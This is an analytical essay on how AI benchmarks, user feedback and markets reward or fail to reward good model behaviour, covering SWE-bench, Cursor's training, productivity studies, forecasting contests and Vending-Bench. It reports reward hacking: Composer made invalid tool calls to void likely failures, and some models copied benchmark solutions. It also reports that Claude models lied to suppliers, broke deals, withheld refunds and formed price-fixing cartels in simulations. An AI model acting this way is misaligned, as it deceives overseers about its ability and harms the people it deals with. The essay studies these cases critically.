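| Florida sues | June 2026 | about 14 months |
| Eight more states sue | 14 October 2026 | about 18 months |

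The suits cover ChatGPT's behaviour more broadly, so they aren't all responses to one update. Still, the eight states filed eight months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and filing is only the first step. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta over harm to children in 2023, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

In a lawsuit, a court can examine months of conversations and what happened to the user afterwards, which a thumbs-down rating doesn't record. If the suits against OpenAI take as long as Meta's did, they will end in about 2029. OpenAI will have replaced its default model several times by then, so a penalty would mostly affect how it trains and tests later models.

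## SWE-bench and the race for headline scores

Users' votes are a poor guide to whether advice is good. Coding tests look like a safer target for developers because a program either passes a test or it doesn't. For about a year and a half, the most prominent coding test was SWE-bench Verified, which measures how often a model can fix real problems in real software.

### How the test works

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from the records of 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report bugs or request features in "issues". A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

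Each SWE-bench task consists of a resolved software issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The model reads both and writes a patch, or code change. The evaluation then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes if the patch solves the problem. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass, which guards against damage to the rest of the program. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

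Some of SWE-bench's original tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to solve. OpenAI therefore had experienced programmers review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024), and scores on them soon became standard in model launches. The best models solved 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in early 2025, 74.9 percent by that August and 80.9 percent by February 2026.

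### What developers did to raise their scores

Reinforcement learning suits this kind of task because the tests can serve as the reward. Developers can build thousands of similar tasks from other projects without using the 500 in the benchmark. In July 2025, the Agentica project and the company Together AI trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 such tasks, which raised its benchmark score by about 20 points, to 42 percent. This is a real gain in skill, but the training rewards only what the tests check.

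Developers also tune the harness around the model, so a score reflects both. Epoch AI warns in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness for the test in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not mean a better model.

Developers can also raise a score by letting the model attempt each task several times. A model that solves a task 40 percent of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), although the developer still needs a way to pick out the good attempt. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported a score of 62.3 percent for ordinary runs, which is the performance customers got when they paid for one attempt. It also reported 70.3 percent for a setup that made several attempts in parallel, threw out patches that broke the project's existing tests, and used a scoring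 model to choose among the rest.

### Why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate issues, but the model gets a description of only one.

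The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 had struggled with. Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16 percent of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, so a model at 80.9 percent could improve by at most 2.7 points.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or descriptions word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details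 of the fix, including line numbers. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test and no longer showed meaningful improvement. The second claim is probably too strong, because the audit doesn't establish how many points leaks added to any model's score, and there is separate evidence that later models wrote better patches.

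### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a test with longer tasks. Anthropic and Z.ai soon cited it in their launches, according to the software company Hyrax (2026). The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. By July, OpenAI had audited this test as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two.

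The more lenient of OpenAI's two reviews classed 27.4 percent of the tasks as broken, including 4.1 percent whose tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. A correct patch could easily fail the other broken tasks, which make up about 23 percent of the total. Yet the best model failed fewer than 20 percent of all tasks, so it must have passed some of these, either by guessing the missing details or by finding the answer.

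Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because, as The Decoder reports, some models copied the correct solution from a project's history. After a different test replaced it, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. It may have been bad at SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, or it may have ranked lower because it copied less than its rivals.

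OpenAI did not name another successor, but it still leads with scores. *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch page from September 2026, opens with 98 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 99.9 percent on an abstract reasoning test and 100 percent on a hacking test. For coding, Artificial Analysis now uses two tests in its main index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, checks whether a code change is good enough for a maintainer to merge.

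### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

FrontierCode's question matters because a patch can pass every test and still be one that maintainers would reject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

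METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers reviewing them accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34 percent acceptance rate becomes a score of 50. After this correction, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

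Some of the rejected patches were only wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, a difference that a pass rate does not show.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The reviewers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and all five models are now old. The result still shows that a developer who selects on pass rates gives a sloppy patch as much credit as a good one, but it doesn't show that models can't write acceptable patches. Maintainers could also find these faults in a single review, before anyone had worked with the code for months.

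### Guessing and the Artificial Analysis index

An average of many tests is harder to game than any single test. It can also give very different models nearly the same score. The main index from Artificial Analysis combines nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One of the nine, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis uses it to calculate what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

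guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all answers that were not correct, including refusals

A model that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, answers 295 wrongly and declines the other 205 has a rate of 295/500, or 59 percent. That is the actual rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second on the index at its launch in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, with 65. The table adds the rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

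| Model | Index score, November 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 55% |

Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, guessed only 4 percent of the time, as 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) notes.

The index penalizes guessing only lightly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10 percent of the total weight to the share of these questions a model gets right and 5 percent to not guessing. Astra's guessing rate is 48 points higher than Carbon's, which lowers its index score by 0.05 × 48 = 2.4 points relative to Carbon's. Astra still finished two points ahead because it did better on other tests.

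These weights don't encourage wild guessing. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest. It gets 5 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing, for a total of 10. If it guesses at the rest and gets a fifth of them right, its accuracy rises to 60 percent, which is worth 6 points. But its guessing rate is now 100 percent, so it gets no points for not guessing and its total falls to 6. A developer that cared only about the index would still want a model that declines questions it would otherwise have to guess at.

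Other improvements raise the index more than restraint does. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, even though its guessing rate was 59 percent, up from the 51 percent that Artificial Analysis had measured for the older model in September. The eight extra points of guessing lowered its index score by only 0.4 points. In the equations for correlated traits, the index puts a small selection gradient on restraint, so it can easily favor a change that raises the other scores but also increases guessing.

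A buyer therefore can't infer from a high rank that a model will decline to answer instead of inventing an answer. That may not matter to someone who checks every answer, but an invented answer is far worse than a refusal for someone who can't, so the overall ranking is the wrong measure for that buyer.

Some early users of GPT-6.2 Astra disliked it for reasons that the index mostly doesn't measure. Eight minutes after its release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes feedback as mostly negative. He finds the model very intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right about the graders, that is also a problem for the index, because language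 models judge the quality of the work in tests that make up 35 percent of it. These are impressions, though, and annoyed users tend to write more than contented ones.

The choice of tests also affects which model leads. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) showed that model tied with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on its index. A month later, on version 5 of the index, GPT-6 Astra led by seven or eight points. Most of that gap presumably came from the new tests. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka keeps scores from different versions separate in his gallery of model designs.

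### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks can show buyers something they would struggle to learn from using a model. A customer who asks about an obscure regulation and gets a confident reply may never find out that the model made it up. If a benchmark publishes how often the model guesses, the customer can check before buying.

Developers seem to have responded once the guessing rate was public. Artificial Analysis published the test in November 2025 and soon added it to its Intelligence Index (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a guessing rate of 88 percent. The rate for its next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and the rates for the Gemini 4 models were far lower still. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6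 Astra. Low guessing also became a selling point, appearing alongside the model's rank in the headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*.

The timing doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the improvement, because customers were complaining about invented answers long before it came out. Artificial Analysis has also revised the questions, so comparisons over time are rough. Both companies' newest models guess more than the ones just before them. Still, a change of questions is unlikely to explain falls of 40 points or more, and I'd be surprised if publication had nothing to do with them.

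Scores also predict usefulness to some extent. In METR's study, the maintainers accepted more patches from the later Claude models, which had higher SWE-bench scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the hidden tests didn't measure. Either Anthropic was selecting for quality in some other way, or quality improved along with the skills the tests measure. Acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this gap weak, and the gap is not significant among models that led the field when they came out.

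Test designers have also learned from the failures. In FrontierCode, which makes up 15 percent of the index, a patch scores zero if it fails any essential check or if a scanner detects that the model looked up the solution. A language model applies part of the marking scheme, so a patch may still score higher than a maintainer would rate it.

Newer tests also use longer tasks, but they measure less than their labels suggest. AA-Briefcase, another 15 percent of the index, consists of business projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of files and up to 500 steps per task. The model does each task in a separate run, without carrying over its earlier work. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis may give every model the same set of earlier results. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means a model's bad decision in week one doesn't harm its work in week three.

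## Coding assistants: accepted suggestions and lasting code

A benchmark ends when the tests finish, but code in a real project stays for other people to read, change and debug. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, has described in detail how it learns from users within hours, and outside researchers have measured the editor's effects over days and months. A lot of code depends on tools like this. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approve.

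### Training on accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a company post from September 2025, explain how Cursor trains it on users' responses. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and gets nothing when it shows no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

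0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing nothing when that chance is below 25 percent. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

This kind of training needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect responses. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they didn't want. This is an improvement, but in the simplified version the model is rewarded when the user presses the key to accept a suggestion, before anyone has run the code.

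### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's own model for larger jobs, in which it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, and checks the new version on its own tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 percent.

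Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure didn't count. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, Composer would have edited far less. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward calculation.

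Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that fooling real users is harder than gaming a simulated test, because people trying to get something done notice when it doesn't work. This is convincing for faults users notice quickly. But Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon to show whether the code will be hard to change months later.

Cursor does have one longer-term measure, the "Keep Rate", which Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It is the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's project after fixed intervals, and Cursor uses it to compare versions of the harness. A low rate usually means that someone had to redo the work. A high rate is more ambiguous, since code can also survive because nobody has read it or because it is so tangled that people avoid changing it.

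Cursor expects agents to work alone for hours at a time. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. According to its research blog, the company has also begun training Composer on tasks too long to fit in the model's working memory, by having it summarize its progress. Both steps lengthen the stretch of work that feedback covers, but only from minutes to hours.

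### Slower work that felt faster

Programmers can misjudge how fast they work with an assistant. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

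Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when AI was available. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts also expected savings, with economists predicting 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers knew within hours how long each task had taken, but they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. A market can therefore reward an assistant for speed it doesn't deliver, even when the outcome is known almost immediately.

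The trial was small, and its setting was hard for AI. The developers knew their code extremely well, and only 44 percent had used Cursor before. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might well speed up the same developers.

### Newer tools, weaker experiments

AI coding assistants probably save developers some time. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with a margin from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

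METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI saves 5 percent of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 50 percent on the other three, the average saving is 18.5 percent. But if developers withhold those three tasks, the measured saving is only 5 percent. METR calls its new data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, and is redesigning the study.

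Other estimates are much higher but rest on weaker evidence. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

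The best recent evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests. The average active developer wrote 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so developers were not just splitting up their work. After comparing developers with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, He, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Most of that effect built up as developers used the tools more.

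The size of this effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of only 14 to 18 percent, which could be due to chance, though these methods tend to understate effects that grow over time. Developers gained 44 percent in newer projects but only 12 percent in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with METR's finding that developers worked more slowly with AI on mature code.

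The 19 percent slowdown may therefore not hold for today's assistants. The gap between what people believed about their speed and what METR measured is harder to dismiss, because no later study has shown that users have become better at judging it.

### Projects six months later

The effects on a whole project take longer to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, dating each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. It compared them with 1,380 projects that had no such file, matched on language, age and recent activity.

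Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. Suppose complexity rises by 56 percent among adopters and by 10 percent elsewhere. On a logarithmic scale, the effect of adoption is

ln(1.56) − ln(1.10) = 0.35

which is a rise of about 42 percent. This is only right if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Their trends before adoption were consistent with that, but can't prove it.

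| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) | +2.6%, not significant |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0%, not significant |
| Automated warnings | +30.3% |
| Complexity | +41.6% |

The warnings come from software that scans code for likely bugs, security holes and poor style. Complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow.

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed higher, mostly because of the amount of new code. When He, Miller and colleagues controlled for each project's size and growth rate, the effect on warnings disappeared and the effect on complexity fell to 9 percent.

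More complex code slowed projects down later, but complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost. The boost more likely disappeared because many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, so it can't be used to tell whether anyone kept using it.

Those observations end in August 2025. A later study of autonomous coding agents found similar damage, with about 18 percent more warnings and 39 percent more complexity. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed that study's data, comparing projects that had written instructions for their AI tools with projects that hadn't. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 27 percent in those with instructions and by 53 percent in those without. The researchers acknowledge that careful teams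 may be more likely to write instructions, which may explain the difference. Either way, customers of similar tools can end up with very different code, so a buyer who blames the assistant for messy code may be mistaken.

### Faults that survive

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked at individual faults. They found 302,600 commits that carried the mark of an AI assistant, including Cursor, Claude and GitHub Copilot, and scanned the code before and after each one. They then checked whether the faults that the commit had introduced were still there in the project's latest version:

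| Age of the fault | Faults tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Old faults were about as likely as recent ones to remain in the code. This suggests that developers tend to fix a fault early or leave it, although the old and recent faults also come from different periods and tool versions. A measure like Cursor's Keep Rate would probably count the code containing these surviving faults as a success.

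About 89 percent of the faults were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the faults reported by the scan by hand and found that about 14 percent were false alarms. The study has no comparison with code written by people, so it can't show whether AI leaves more lasting faults than a human programmer would.

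Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment cited by He, Agarwal and colleagues, developers who took over code written with AI had no more trouble changing it than usual. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about flat. But the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Their study did not measure defects, outages or how easy the code was to maintain.

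*Vibe Coding* reports data from Faros AI, a company that tracks engineering work, on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. These changes occurred as companies used more AI, but that doesn't prove AI caused them.

### Who finds out, and about which version

Much more information is available about the first few seconds of a suggestion's life than about the following months:

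| Result | When it appears | Amount of data | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer accepts a suggestion | Seconds | 400 million requests a day | Cursor |
| User keeps an edit or complains | Within an hour | Billions of tokens per training cycle | Cursor |
| Task takes more or less time than without AI | Hours or days | 246 tasks | METR |
| Reviewers get overloaded, or reverse changes | Weeks or months | 196,212 pull requests | The customer |
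| Code becomes harder to change | Months | 806 projects | Whoever maintains it |

Cursor sees early results, such as whether users accept a suggestion, and can act on them the same day. Later results, such as whether the code lasts, mostly reach its customers, or people who inherit the code and had no say in choosing the tool.

By then the tool has usually changed. Cursor launched the first Composer on 29 October 2025 (Willison 2025) and was already testing improvements to version 1.5 by the following March. If it really released a new version every five hours, code that caused trouble after nine months would have come from a model about 1,300 versions old. Customers also switch tools. The company with the doubling target gave its developers Cursor in early 2025 and dropped it in February 2026, by which time most had switched to Anthropic's Claude Code. A fault that Cursor introduced in the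 summer of 2025 and that surfaced the next spring would have appeared too late to affect that decision.

A fault discovered late can still count against the brand or the training recipe, as long as later models inherit the behavior of earlier ones. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, so problems with one are some guide to problems with the other. But when Cursor released version 2.5, it was also training a much larger model from scratch, which might have different faults.

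Tracing a fault to a particular model is often the harder part. Cursor lets users choose among models from several developers, so knowing that a developer used Cursor doesn't identify the model that wrote the code. Liu and colleagues could identify the assistant behind each commit, but they grouped all versions of Claude together. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the usage records didn't include which model a developer had used. A manager there who found a serious bug could perhaps have traced it to Claude Code, but not to a particular version of Claude.

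### What professional buyers can do about it

Businesses don't have to rely on how fast an assistant feels. Databricks, for one, tests models on its own code before it changes the default. A proper trial of speed takes a lot of work, though. METR's 246 tasks left a margin of error of about 18.5 percentage points either way. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, getting it down to 5 points would take roughly

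246 × (18.5 / 5)² ≈ 3,400 tasks

At two hours each and the $150 an hour that METR paid, that is about $1 million of work. A large company has to do that much work anyway, so it only needs to assign the assistants at random. A small company can't do this and has to rely on others' results.

Buyers can also learn something about quality on the day an assistant writes the code, rather than waiting nine months. They can run the kind of scan that He, Miller and colleagues used to count warnings and score complexity, and an assistant's developer could add the same measures to its training reward. These measures would provide part of the later result early, but models could learn to game them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions to get a better complexity score.

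Even buyers equipped to measure more than output may not do so. The company with the doubling target kept detailed records and put no limits on its developers' AI use, but its announced target was the number of merged pull requests. That number reflected the increase in output but not the decline in human review.

Bad code may matter less if a better model can clean it up later, and there is some support for this. In the data that Liu and colleagues collected up to March 2026, AI commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). In one project, Copilot wrote a command that could have let attackers run their own code, and a later Copilot-assisted commit removed the risk. But the AI commits introduced more logic errors than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Newer models may well do better on both.

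If the cost of repairing a fault halves every six months, a fault that would cost $500 to fix today will cost about $177 in nine months. A buyer who cares mainly about speed is then making a reasonable choice, at least for faults that do no harm in the meantime. Later repair can't undo some harms, such as the leak of a customer database. Cheap repair would also weaken the market's response to faults. If next year's assistant quietly fixes this year's mistakes, customers have less reason to ask which model made them, and that model's developer has less reason to change how it builds models.

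## Forecasting contests and simulated businesses, where results come later

Few buyers of coding assistants wait months to see how well the code works. Forecasting contests can score a forecast only after the event, simulated businesses compress a year of trading into a single run, and some companies charge for AI only when it succeeds. Any of these might reward long-horizon competence more directly than a user's thumbs-up or a coding test does.

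### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Every four months it runs a contest with $50,000 in prizes for AI forecasting bots, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. A team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answers some of the same questions. A typical bot is a general language model in a harness that searches the news, asks the model for several forecasts and combines them.

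In the spring 2025 contest, bots had two hours for each question, while the Pros had two days and could discuss it with one another, according to Metaculus's analysis. The outcome of every question became known within the quarter, so the wait was about three months at most.

To compare the teams on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score:

score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_Pros)

where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. At −20, the bots gave the true outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did, for example 49 percent where the Pros gave 60.

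The logarithm in the scoring rule penalizes overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70 percent while another says 90. The second forecaster gains 25 points on the first if the event happens and loses 110 if it doesn't, an average loss of 15 points per question. Forecasters can therefore expect their best score when they report what they believe.

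### From 20 points behind to a tie

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for every season that had a comparison with the Pros. The team combines the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
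| Winter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last range follows from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer result is a statistical tie, and it would still have been one if the bots had finished two points ahead. Narrowing the range to plus or minus one point would take about 40 times as many questions, or 13 years of contests at the present rate.

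The bots improved too much between spring 2025 and spring 2026 for luck to explain it. The best people still have an edge over individual bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

In September 2026, an AI also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a contest open to both people and bots (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026)). De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AIs in five of the top ten places a few weeks before it ended. He works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts, but he compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI has caught up.

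Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the questions in Metaculus' bot contests are all short-term. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the matter, but the objection is sound because a contest that ends within months can't show whether a model can foresee a decision's effects five years later.

Forecasting is also only part of long-horizon competence, because a forecaster doesn't have to act on the forecast. A shopkeeper deciding whether to raise her prices has to answer a conditional question: what will happen to sales if she does? *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AIs still trailed top human forecasters on conditional questions.

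### A simulated year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, requires an agent to act. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

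In the original 2025 version, agents often misread delivery dates, forgot orders they had placed, or got stuck on a trivial problem and never recovered. Newer models mostly stay on task for the whole year. They lose money in more ordinary ways, such as overpaying for stock or trusting the wrong supplier. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* lists scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 in a test with three competing machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in a year without competitors, so scores could still rise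 a lot.

Opus 5 earned its money dishonestly. The three models could email one another under pseudonyms, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. Opus 5 went further by breaking 11 agreements, telling suppliers about better offers that didn't exist, and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds (Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*). Opus 4.6 had earlier promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided that "every dollar matters" and kept the money.

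The scores can't establish Retail Systems' claim that Opus 5 won only by lying and breaking deals, because nobody has reported what the same model earns when it has to be honest. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described another Claude model, Fable 5, lying to a supplier and starting a price-fixing scheme. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Yet it underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. Dishonesty therefore isn't enough for a high score, though it may have helped Opus 5.

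A year is long for an AI test, but any score with an end date leaves out later costs. If withholding a $3 refund carries a 1 in 20 chance of a $200 penalty 18 months later, the expected cost is $10, but a twelve-month balance shows only the $3 saved. Price-fixing is similar, since real cartels can operate for years before a court fines them. A developer that selected models by their Vending-Bench balance would get models that are better at running a shop but might also be more dishonest.

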